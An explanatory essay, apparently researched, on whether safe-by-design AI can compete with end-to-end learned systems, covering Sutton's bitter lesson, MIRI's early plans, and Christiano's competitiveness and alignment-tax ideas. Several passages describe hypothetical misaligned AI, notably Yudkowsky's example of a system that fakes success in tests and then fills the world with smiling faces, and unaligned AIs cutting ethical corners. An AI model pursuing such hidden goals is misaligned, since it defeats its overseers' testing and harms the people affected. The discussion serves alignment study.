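# The bitter lesson and the competitiveness of safe-by-design AI

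## The bitter lesson and the argument against safety by design

The phrase "the bitter lesson" comes from the title of a short essay that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in March 2019. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin in the long run.

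The essay is about how to make AI work well, but some people concerned with AI safety have extended its argument to safety. They reason that if hand-built knowledge keeps losing, hand-built safety will lose too. They expect an AI system that engineers have made safe, using parts they understand and rules they chose, to fall behind systems that learn everything from data, and a safe system can't protect anyone if nobody uses it. If they are right, several current research programmes will become irrelevant, however sound their engineering.

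### Four cases and one cause

Sutton's evidence comes from the history of AI. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations and picking the best. The result dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to encode what strong players understand about the game. They said that brute force had won this time but was not a general strategy, and that people did not play chess that way.

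Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Programmers had put great effort into using human knowledge of the game to reduce search, but that work proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. Learning also mattered, because programs learned to estimate how good a position was by playing against themselves.

In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored an early competition in speech recognition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation, and they won.

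Early computer vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or hand-designed descriptions of distinctive points in an image. Modern systems discard all this and do much better. They keep only convolution, which means applying the same small filter at every position in the image, and a few similar assumptions. But convolution itself relies on the human knowledge that a cat looks much the same in the left corner of a picture as in the right, so even the successful methods on Sutton's list kept some structure.

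Sutton attributes all four results to the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers nevertheless work as if their computing power will stay constant, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the price halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A hand-written rule about rooks gains little from the extra computation, whereas search and learning use it to play better. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who published rough notes on the essay, expects the fall in costs to slow, but guesses that they will still drop by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades.

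Sutton grants that a team can in principle use both knowledge and computation. In practice, he argues, time spent on one is time not spent on the other, people become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method so that it makes poorer use of more computation. The last point matters most for what follows, because it implies that built-in structure not only wastes effort but also limits what a method can gain from more computation.

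Sutton also concedes that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", though he says progress later flattens out. Deep Blue, the first case on his list, won by combining search with such knowledge. Nielsen points out that at its peak the machine evaluated about 200 million positions a second, but it did so using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One such feature, about rooks behind a pawn that may soon capture something, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. The pure version of Sutton's lesson reached chess only some twenty years later, when DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game from nothing but the rules. Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that the same approach would have lost heavily to Deep Blue in 1997.

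### Learned systems and engineered structure

The systems that now dominate AI are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights during training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes down rules for the task. Whatever rules the trained network follows are spread across its weights without labels, so even its makers struggle to explain how it reaches an answer.

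Developers train large language models, the networks behind chatbots, in stages. Dung and Mai (2025) describe the standard recipe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing (pretraining), then to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then to produce the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Most of the model's abilities come from pretraining. The later stages, which include most of the safety training, mainly bring out and steer those abilities.

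End-to-end learning means training one system from raw input to final output, with no hand-designed stages. In a traditional self-driving car, one module detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans a path. An end-to-end system, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) defines it, maps sensor data directly to steering and braking. It improves with more training data, but people find it hard to understand why it did what it did. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists disadvantages of the modular design. Errors compound from one module to the next. Each module is optimized for its own target, which may not be good driving. Each module also passes on only a summary of what it received, so if a detector reports only "pedestrian, four metres", later modules cannot use the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

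George Hotz, founder of the driving-software company comma, applied the bitter lesson to driving software in *Where the bitter lesson ends* (2024). He argued that human DNA contains no reference to traffic cones and people learn about them from experience, so a driving program should contain no code about cones either. Language models also fit the definition of end-to-end learning, because a single network turns input text into output text, even though its training has stages.

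Engineered structure is any part or limit of an AI system that people specify rather than leave to learning, such as a cone detector or a speed limit. Safety by design means making a system safe through how it is built or trained, rather than correcting it later. Dung and Mai use the term more narrowly, for attempts to build systems with principled guarantees of safety. They observe that most such attempts either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard recipe, because it is very hard to prove anything mathematically about a network's behaviour.

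Safety structure comes in four main kinds. Modules are the most familiar. For example, if a car's object detector is a separate module, engineers can test it by itself. A second kind is interpretable networks, in which researchers change the network's architecture so that people can follow its internal workings. They might force most of the connections to zero and trace the few that remain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, contrasts this approach with analyzing a network after it has been trained.

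Formal world models are more ambitious. They are mathematical descriptions of the environment precise enough to prove statements about what a system will cause. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named a family of approaches that rely on such models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives an example of a statement a verifier might prove: there is at most a 1% chance that the temperature of a certain subsystem will exceed 15°C while it operates. Finally, fixed rules constrain a learned system without changing its internals. For example, a monitor can hand control to a simple backup controller whenever the sensor data stray from what the model predicted.

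Not every safe design adds parts or rules. Scientist AI, a proposal from the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, keeps the neural network but trains it to explain and predict rather than act in pursuit of goals.

### The argument and its four premises

Put in order, the case against all of this runs as follows.

1. General methods that exploit growing computation overtake systems with built-in human knowledge.
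2. Safety structure is built-in human knowledge of that kind, or limits learning in the same way.
3. Developers and customers will choose the more capable system over the safer one.
4. The overtaking happens before or during the period when a safe design matters most.

The claims about computation and safety structure together imply that systems with such structure will fall behind in ability. Adding the claim about what people choose implies that these systems will fall out of use, and adding the claim about timing implies that this will happen by the time a catastrophe is possible. Safety work must therefore fit end-to-end learned systems, since those are the ones that will be running.

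Most sources give only part of the argument, and people who start from the same lesson draw different conclusions. Nate Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), takes the lesson to suggest that the fastest path to more powerful systems will continue to reveal little about how they work. He concludes that humanity should stop and look for another route. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), notes that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment and crude tricks, and is sceptical of attempts to solve safety by mathematical theory. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out a related company policy of looking for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable.

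Jesse Hoogland comes closest to deriving a rule from Sutton. In *The Sweet Lesson* (2025), he proposes, as a corollary of the bitter lesson, that solutions to AI safety should scale with computation. But his examples include Scientist AI, because its estimates of danger should become more accurate the longer it computes. Hoogland's criterion is whether more computation makes a system safer, regardless of whether people designed it, so some systems that the four-premise argument would reject satisfy it.

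Sutton did not draw this conclusion. *The Bitter Lesson* does not mention safety and measures success only by capability, such as winning matches or recognising more speech. Sutton did discuss safety in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay with David Silver of Google DeepMind. Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that agents which learn from their own experience over long periods will give people fewer chances to intervene, and may be harder to interpret. They also argue that people could correct such an agent's goals step by step as signs of human concern appear, though without any guarantee of perfect alignment. This remedy relies on learning, so it fits the argument's conclusion, but they do not say that designs with more structure are bound to lose.

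The argument needs all of its premises, and each requires a different kind of evidence. The historical record can help test whether general methods always overtake built-in knowledge, but experiments that give both kinds of system increasing amounts of computation and compare the results would be better evidence. Sutton chose his four examples because they support his thesis, so they do not show how often general methods win, and later critics have offered counterexamples. Sutton is also less categorical than many who cite him. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called the lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy. He was also unsure whether language models are an instance of it, since they use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge. His doubt poses a difficulty for the argument,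 which usually treats language models as the general method that wins.

The premise that safety structure resembles the knowledge in Sutton's cases needs the most support. The chess knowledge was about how to win. A rule that switches to a backup controller when the readings look wrong contains no advice about good driving. It reflects how much risk people will accept, and nothing in the four cases is like that. The premise can apply to such rules only through its second half, which covers limits that reduce performance even though they contain no expertise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives an example of such a limit, in which agents explain their reasoning in a form people can read but might work more slowly as a result. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for machine thought, which would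 make the loss of performance lasting.

Formal world models seem more vulnerable to the bitter lesson, because Sutton lists simple ways of thinking about space, objects and multiple agents among the things researchers should not build in. Ammann partly defends them in a reply to critics, arguing that a model can correctly bound a temperature below 50 degrees without describing everything that determines it. The premise may well hold for one kind of structure and fail for another. Settling the question would require measuring how the performance loss from each kind of structure changes as systems grow. Safe-by-design systems could remain competitive with a constant 5% loss, but not with one that doubles with every generation of models.

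The third premise is about people rather than machines, so the relevant evidence is what firms build and buy, and what laws and insurers let them sell. Dung and Mai think private frontier laboratories are unlikely to accept a high safety tax (the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system) because they fear falling behind, though publicly financed projects would face less of that pressure. This argument from incentives is plausible, but the car industry complicates it. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* credits end-to-end designs with better performance, yet reports in January 2026 that classical modular systems still dominate on the road, with mixtures of the two beginning to appear. A count of deployed systems cannot show whether this reflects a preference for designs that engineers can check or a delay before the switch to end-to-end designs.

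The remaining question is timing, which the essay barely addresses. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Sutton says only that the extra computation arrives over a slightly longer time than a typical research project, and his cases are two decades apart. Suppose the critical period, when the choice of AI design decides whether a catastrophe happens, falls within the next few years. Then a structure that helps in the short term and hinders later might be what is needed, and Sutton's concession would count in favour of safety by design.

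A safe design may also never catch up with frontier systems, a risk unrelated to the bitter lesson. Introducing an interview with Bengio, the career advice organisation and podcast producer 80,000 Hours (2026) reports critics' worry that frontier systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Judging that risk requires forecasts of AI progress and realistic estimates of how long a safe system takes to build, which the history of chess and Go does not provide.

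## Early hopes for transparently designed AI and why they faded

Some of the first people to worry about advanced AI hoped to build it themselves, on principles they understood, before anyone else built it carelessly. Their main organization was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000. At first, MIRI aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to the question of how to give such an AI good aims, which he called the Friendly AI problem.

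Early plans for AI laid out a whole mind, so anyone who built a machine from them would know what each part was for. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divides intelligence into five levels, which from bottom to top are code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

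Yudkowsky wanted a design whose reasoning people could analyse mathematically, and he was fairly flexible about what went into it. He was not arguing for expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken down from human specialists. In November 2008 he wrote about the dispute between logic-based AI and "connectionist" AI, meaning neural networks. In the summary that MinibearRex (2012) reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, these are just two of many possible designs. Yudkowsky mocked people who still thought neural networks revolutionary after thirty years without real AI, but he added that the thirty years proved nothing in particular.

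### Muehlhauser's case for transparent methods

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, set out the case for transparency in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He presented it as a common view among engineers, though one with complications. People can judge a black box only by its inputs and outputs. Testing gives some confidence, but nobody can test every possible input. Engineers who can also inspect a system's internals have more ways to check that it will behave as intended.

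More capable methods seemed to be less transparent. Muehlhauser quoted Nusser, who wrote in a 2009 work on safety-related applications that neural networks predict better than rule systems, decision trees and linear models but are harder to interpret. Muehlhauser put reliability ahead of capability where a malfunction could kill people. He suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques that make opaque methods easier to inspect.

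He also quoted a chapter on machine ethics by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They warned that it may be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network made a particular judgment. They thought decision trees and Bayesian networks were "much more transparent to programmer inspection". A decision tree is a series of questions that a reader can follow to an answer, and a Bayesian network is a diagram showing which facts bear on which others, with probabilities attached. Both can learn from data, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky were recommending one kind of machine learning over another.

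Muehlhauser was less sure of the ranking. He noted that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no familiar concept may be no easier to understand than a large neural network. A logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he did not know whether that would hold for 100,000 of each. At that size, people could at least query the Bayesian network for the probability it assigned to something, which the logical system might not allow. He also wondered how much of a system's transparency comes from the method and how much from a good user interface.

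These doubts about scale seem more damaging than Muehlhauser suggested. If a transparent method must grow enormously to do what a neural network does, it may stop being transparent. He offered no measurements either way.

Logic-based systems also appealed because engineers can sometimes prove that such a system meets a mathematical specification. By 2013 they had done this for parts of flight-control systems, pacemakers and operating systems. But a proof covers only the hazards that the specification's writers foresaw. And in one project often cited as a major success, engineers had applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the system.

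### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three friendly critics to argue about MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements once all five were happy with it. The 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), is edited and partly paraphrased, so its wording is not always what people said.

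Karnofsky asked whether engineers have to build safety in from the ground up. Muehlhauser answered that engineers who need guarantees about an autopilot's behaviour choose a very different architecture from the one they would choose if they only wanted to solve the problem with little design effort. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would be similar. The easiest and fastest route to AGI, he said, was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which no one who had thought about safety from the beginning would build.

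More than five years before Sutton's essay, MIRI's own director conceded that he expected the safe design to be slower than the unsafe one. Later that day, Muehlhauser called it quite a reasonable objection to ask how a nonprofit team could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he did not really think in those terms, and that he looked at the problem and tried to pull resources towards it.

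Yudkowsky was more open to learned components than his reputation suggests. Amodei asked whether he would put a vision system in a Friendly AI if Google sold one that was about as good as the human visual cortex, built by statistical learning, and hard to understand inside. Yudkowsky said he was basically happy to, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the module only formed beliefs about the world. He worried about parts that choose actions, and above all about parts that control how the system rewrites itself, since a mistake there could permanently change its purpose.

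Self-modification mattered so much because MIRI expected AI systems to modify themselves extensively. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine clever enough to improve itself would then find further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. If so, the designers' intentions would have to survive a long series of rewrites that no person checks.

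He thought the order of construction was crucial. A designer who started with a safe architecture would find many places inside it where almost any method would do. He was "much gloomier" about starting with a large collection of working methods and then trying to add a safe architecture on top. Parts of the collection might be reusable, but probably not the whole. He thought that specifying the right goal was about 10% of the work, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI so that the goal would survive self-improvement. The plan therefore required a lot of work, because MIRI could not wait for someone else to build an AGI and then just add the right goal.

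Steinhardt thought the choice was a matter of degree, because the more technical safety research people have done, the later in development they can add safety. Building it in from the start needs the least technical work but requires persuading whoever builds AGI to do so. Amodei similarly asked why safety had to reach down to the lowest level of processing, when an AI with an opaque vision module could learn that module's limitations.

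Steinhardt and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would count as good evidence of safety. Steinhardt favoured statistical methods and doubted that logical ones would scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky also thought formal logic was a bad fit for the outside world, but he hoped to prove theorems about how the AI reasons under uncertainty, while leaving the world itself uncertain. He trusted statistical guarantees only for new cases drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones. If a thousand such cases had gone well, the next probably would too, but he thought this guarantee would no longer apply once the AI had become far more intelligent.

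Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy in 10,000 tests. Its actual goal is to produce smiles, and while its powers are modest, it can do so only by making people happy. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because an AI with such a brittle grasp of happiness could hardly have functioned up to that point. Yudkowsky answered that the AI had understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along, and that its programmers had misunderstood the AI.

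This view rested on a claim about beliefs and goals. An AI that thinks things fall upwards will soon run into trouble and can correct itself, but nothing in the world corrects a goal that is 10% wrong. Amodei, who was more hopeful, suggested that many dangerous AIs would first fail because of mistaken beliefs about the world, so there might be some correlation between an AI's being safe and its working at all. Yudkowsky agreed only that a safe AI has to work, not that a working AI has to be safe. If Amodei was right, developers who pursue capability also make some progress on safety, which reduces the safety tax. If Yudkowsky was right, they have to work on safety separately.

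The group eventually came to the difficulty of transparency, which Amodei called the linchpin. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. He was pessimistic because AI researchers had always looked first for an algorithm that performed well and only then tried to interpret it. When interpretation was hard, they gave up and used the algorithm anyway. Steinhardt thought performance and interpretability were more closely linked, since people have to debug what they build.

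Even decision trees, the favoured example of a transparent method, raised doubts. Yudkowsky said that anyone can read a single decision tree, but that combining many trees to improve predictions loses some of that readability. Steinhardt doubted that combining trees made them much harder to understand, because a single tree may already split the data in ways that mean nothing to a reader. Either view gives reason to doubt a programme of investing in decision trees.

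Yudkowsky also recalled an example he had come up with for the chapter with Bostrom, in which a bank's neural network rejected applicants with typically black names. The bank had not allowed the network to use race, but it used something correlated with race instead. He said something very similar later happened, though he had not expected the prediction to come true.

Yudkowsky had a worse feel for the direction of the field. He said neural networks were still there, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky then distinguished the newer networks from the older ones, saying that researchers had dropped the old mystique and were now happy to have theoretical justifications and transparent internals. Steinhardt agreed, but this view turned out to be a poor guide to the next decade.

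Karnofsky objected that Friendly AI was, if anything, too hard for a small team to solve by pure theory, and that people should leave most of the work until they had better tools, including AI systems they could test. Yudkowsky replied that by then it might be too late. He said he would be keener on building an open academic field if he could see how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without someone learning to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier.

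### From mathematical foundations to policy

In the following years MIRI concentrated on what it called highly reliable agent design, working out complete mathematical accounts of how an AI should reason and decide. One problem was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that follow from an agent's beliefs but would take too long to derive. MIRI's researchers hoped such accounts would help with many kinds of failure at once, because designers who understood what their system was doing would have to guess less.

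Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assessed this programme in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that the existing theories were unsatisfactory and that design mistakes in an advanced AI could be catastrophic. But he gave the programme, once mature, about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe advanced AI, and about 10% after allowing for other research that might make it unnecessary.

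Dewey's main reason was that he could not find a case in which a complete mathematical description of this sort had helped anyone design, explain or repair a working AI system. The best-known example, AIXI, describes an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and it did not seem to have helped much with real systems. He also thought it would be extremely difficult to relate the leading systems of the day to such descriptions, and suspected that any practical approximation might cost too much or lose the desirable properties. He preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people approve of, an approach taken largely from the researcher Paul Christiano. He still favoured some funding for MIRI, partly because so few others were doing the work.

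Dewey said much of his remaining confidence came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. Neural networks went on to dominate, so that part of his 10% has presumably shrunk.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he did not expect a safe AGI to be free of bugs or literally proven safe. He worried about early choices that look small and become very hard to undo. He compared them to how the designers of the C programming language decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text. That decision was still causing security holes decades later. His argument supports thinking early about foundations more than it supports any particular mathematics.

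By 2018 MIRI had a policy of not disclosing results by default and new research directions, which MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes as aiming at "deconfusion". One sought a transparent alternative to neural networks and their usual training method. A commenter on the announcement doubted that this was possible, arguing that any program that can recognise a cat will be pretty complicated, whatever its parts. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to continue. Because of the secrecy, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the ideas were wrong or only unfinished.

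Soares gave a broader explanation in his 2023 post *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. When AI did not yet work very well, researchers tried to develop a theory of cognition. They did not succeed, and most people in the field gave up the ambition. Their successors took the bitter lesson to heart and built enormous networks that they did not understand. Soares still thought understanding was just as necessary, and he considered the prospects of safely directing a smarter-than-human mind quite dim without a science of artificial minds.

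In the same year, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than the leaders had predicted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and in a poll that autumn most of its researchers predicted AGI in under ten years. A copy of MIRI's research page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 gives its focus as trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI through discussions with policymakers.

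### What deep learning refuted

Deep learning refuted the hope that advanced AI would first be built with a design people understood, although Muehlhauser had never claimed that transparency was the faster route. MIRI needed either enough time to finish a slower, transparent design or a field that was moving towards transparency on its own, as Yudkowsky thought it was in 2013, but it got neither.

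The episode is weaker evidence than Sutton's cases that general methods beat built-in knowledge. In his cases, both kinds of program existed, and people could compare their performance. MIRI never completed an AI of its own design, so there was nothing to compare with a neural network. A few researchers with a hard theory and no working system fell behind an industry, which would probably have happened even if the theory was right. The history therefore bears mostly on the fourth premise, about timing. It shows that a safe design can miss the period that matters just because nobody finishes it.

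Deep learning did not refute the belief that understood systems would be safer, since no such systems exist to compare with neural networks. GPT-4 offers some support for Steinhardt and Amodei. It could answer questions about moral dilemmas convincingly, so a network can learn a good deal about human values without anyone writing them down. But Soares points out that this mostly shows the system can predict what people would say, and is little evidence of what it would pursue. Yudkowsky had earlier made the same distinction with his example of smiling faces. The critics correctly expected capable systems to understand people, but the disagreement about goals is still open.

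Soares's essay also contains an argument against the second premise, that safety structure limits a system as hand-built chess knowledge did. He expects that anyone who could see in detail how a language model works would find an incredible mess of coincidences and hacks. He thinks that untangling this mess in order to control the model would also make it more capable, because it would then reach accurate conclusions faster and more reliably. If so, understanding a model does not reduce its performance. He fears that the gains in capability would come before the gains in safety, and that someone nearby would take them. These are predictions, and nobody has yet untangled a large model well enough to test them.

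A reader of the essay found it odd to suggest that AI became less scientific once there were working systems to study. The same reader rejected an account, not from Soares, in which the Wright brothers succeeded because they put steering first while their rivals added engines and crashed. According to the reader, the brothers worked on building better gliders, found that much of the accepted theory of flight was wrong, took their own measurements, and solved the problem of control once they had a good enough glider. This is close to Karnofsky's view that safety research needs capable systems to work on. That view is less reassuring if the first serious AI failure leaves no chance to try again, and Soares expects that at some point a theory of how an AI thinks will have to work on the first high-stakes attempt.

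If the kluge has arrived first, safety researchers have to make a system safe after other people have decided how to build it, the option Yudkowsky was most pessimistic about. On Steinhardt's sliding scale, this is possible but leaves the most technical work to be done.

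## Competitiveness as a requirement on alignment proposals

Paul Christiano, whose approach Daniel Dewey preferred to MIRI's, set out to make AI safe, whatever kind other people built. In November 2016 Christiano argued that people might build AGI with roughly the learning methods they already had, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI. Prosaic alignment means aligning such systems, and he counts an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what people want.

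He claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%. He thought that was enough to justify working on its alignment, because nobody had a method for aligning such a system that a programmer could start implementing, and building the system would not necessarily teach anyone how to align it. Researchers also did not need to know the system's details in advance. Even in the worst case, where every possible design needs its own alignment method, they could work on the likeliest design. If that design has a one in four chance of being the one that gets built, knowing the right design beforehand would make them at most four times as productive.

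Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that impossibility is very hard to establish, because it means ruling out every method anyone might think of. If alignment was impossible, he wanted to find out early, because the world would then have to rely on coordination. Ten years later, the leading AI systems fit his description of prosaic AI fairly well, so he was at least right to focus on it.

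### The demand for low cost

An alignment method could work perfectly and still require people to give up too much. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, part of a post from February 2017, Christiano pointed out that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. Ideally, he wanted aligned systems to be as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. They should need little extra data or computation and no extra engineering for each new task, and the alignment method should not limit developers to particular techniques.

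He also gave a more exact condition, that the share of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. For example, if alignment took the square root of the total resources, it would take 10% of 100 units, 1% of 10,000 and 0.1% of a million. A method that always took 5% would not meet the condition, so the condition is stricter than survival in the market requires.

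Christiano's first reason for being so strict was to guard against wishful thinking. If a method forbids some technique, researchers can see that it is not competitive in general, but they can't tell how far it will fall behind later, and they will be tempted to underestimate the gap. He also argued that no developer can adopt an inefficient method alone, because whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe will, by default, build the most efficient systems. Governments could forbid this, but he expected enforcement to be difficult within a country and harder between countries.

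He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency for the sake of control, but thought coordination would become harder as the loss grew. In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from the month before, Christiano (2017) likewise described falling short as a legal and political problem whose difficulty "depends on how close we got".

### Rivalry and the bitter lesson

Christiano wrote all this more than two years before Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, but he had already drawn a similar conclusion. In 2016 he wrote that one lesson of the previous thirty years was that learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data can do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think. This was one of his reasons for taking prosaic AGI seriously, which required only a modest probability that the pattern would continue.

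The requirement that aligned AI be competitive does not depend on the bitter lesson. In his slides, Christiano starts from a "benchmark AI", meaning whatever system actually works, and asks for an aligned version that is nearly as efficient. If the most capable AI in the world were a program full of hand-written rules, the aligned version would have to keep up with that program.

Paul Christiano cares whether aligned AI is competitive because those who develop AI are rivals. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he said that competitive pressure was "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem. He argued that a country ten years ahead in technology will end up with more of the world's resources, so anyone who goes slowly while others hurry will lose out. But he added that even without rivals, most people want nicer things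 next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical, so perhaps a third of the problem would remain. In 2021 he told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that people worried about what AI is doing may have no good way to opt out if nothing else gets things done as efficiently.

Sutton's lesson is closer to another of Christiano's requirements, that a method be scalable, meaning that it keeps working as the underlying learning algorithm becomes much more powerful. Christiano thought this probably ruled out hand-engineered reward functions, which are formulas that score a learning system's behaviour. An imperfect formula may work for a weak system but fail for a sophisticated enough one. Researchers would then have to keep repairing the method, and the repairs could make it uncompetitive. He expected hand-built assumptions about human values to fail in the same way.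 This supports the second premise, that safety structure holds a system back as built-in knowledge does, but only for hand-written goals, because he made no such argument about separate modules or backup controllers.

### The safety tax

These costs make up the safety tax, also called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, describes two extremes. With no tax, developers lose nothing by aligning a system and have no reason to release an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so people must choose between an unaligned AI and no AI. The entry places the likely tax between these extremes. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that the tax could be below zero, since work on alignment might also make a system more capable.

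In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated lost performance, development costs and delay before release. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If an aligned model matches the unaligned one only when it writes two answers and keeps the better one, it needs twice the computation, so the tax is 100%. His example of development costs was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. He guessed that this training cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The training took about nine months, and OpenAI later cut this to about three.

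Most of the development cost did not depend on the model's size, so its share of the total should shrink as models grow, which Christiano's condition requires. But Leike warned that the same training will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. A method can therefore look cheap just because developers have not yet had to pay for its replacement.

In a 2020 talk, according to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. People can get the tax paid by persuading individual developers to accept it or by helping groups of developers coordinate. Researchers can reduce it by making existing algorithms easier to align or by speeding up progress on algorithms that are already easy to align. Safety by design fits the last of these approaches, although Christiano's own research went into existing methods.

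### Training and performance

Evan Hubinger of MIRI found the idea of competitiveness unclear, so *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides it into two kinds. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished AI could do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

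Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its rivals in building an AI bookkeeper, and for safety it requires an accountant to approve every entry. The AI trains in the usual way and is ready on time, so the design is training-competitive. But the AI takes one second per entry and the accountant takes thirty. A customer with 10,000 entries a day would need 83 hours of an accountant's time, while a rival's bookkeeper working without approval would finish in under three hours. The design is therefore not performance-competitive, and a faster AI would hardly help, because doubling its speed would cut the time per entry only from 31 seconds to 30.5. If the laboratory instead dropped the accountant and spent an extra eighteen months training a network that engineers could inspect, the product might match any rival's, but it would go on sale a year after theirs.

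Safety can slow a system's development or reduce its performance in use, depending on the design. A formal world model takes a long time to write, while a monitor that often hands control to a cautious backup lowers performance for as long as the system runs.

Two months before Hubinger, Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, divided competitiveness slightly differently, into performance, cost and date. He argued that their importance depends on how AI develops. If one system improves so rapidly that its owners gain control of the future, date matters most, and a project whose AI is twice as capable at half the price would lose by finishing 100 days late. If AI takes over the economy over several decades, cost and performance decide the outcome and date hardly matters. Kokotajlo suspected that the case for prosaic alignment is really about date, because people should work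 on aligning prosaic AI in case no other kind can arrive in time. On that reading, the case relies more on the fourth premise, about timing, than on any general superiority of learned systems.

He also saw a problem for every plan in which aligned AIs compete with unaligned ones. At least one of the unaligned AIs will gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners. But the advantage may be small, and would then matter only under extremely intense competition.

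### Tools and agents

Autonomy is one place where that advantage may be large. Holden Karnofsky suggested that AGI could be a tool rather than an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, and the driver decides what to do. An agent would work out the best route in the same way and then drive it. Karnofsky thought a tool AGI could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

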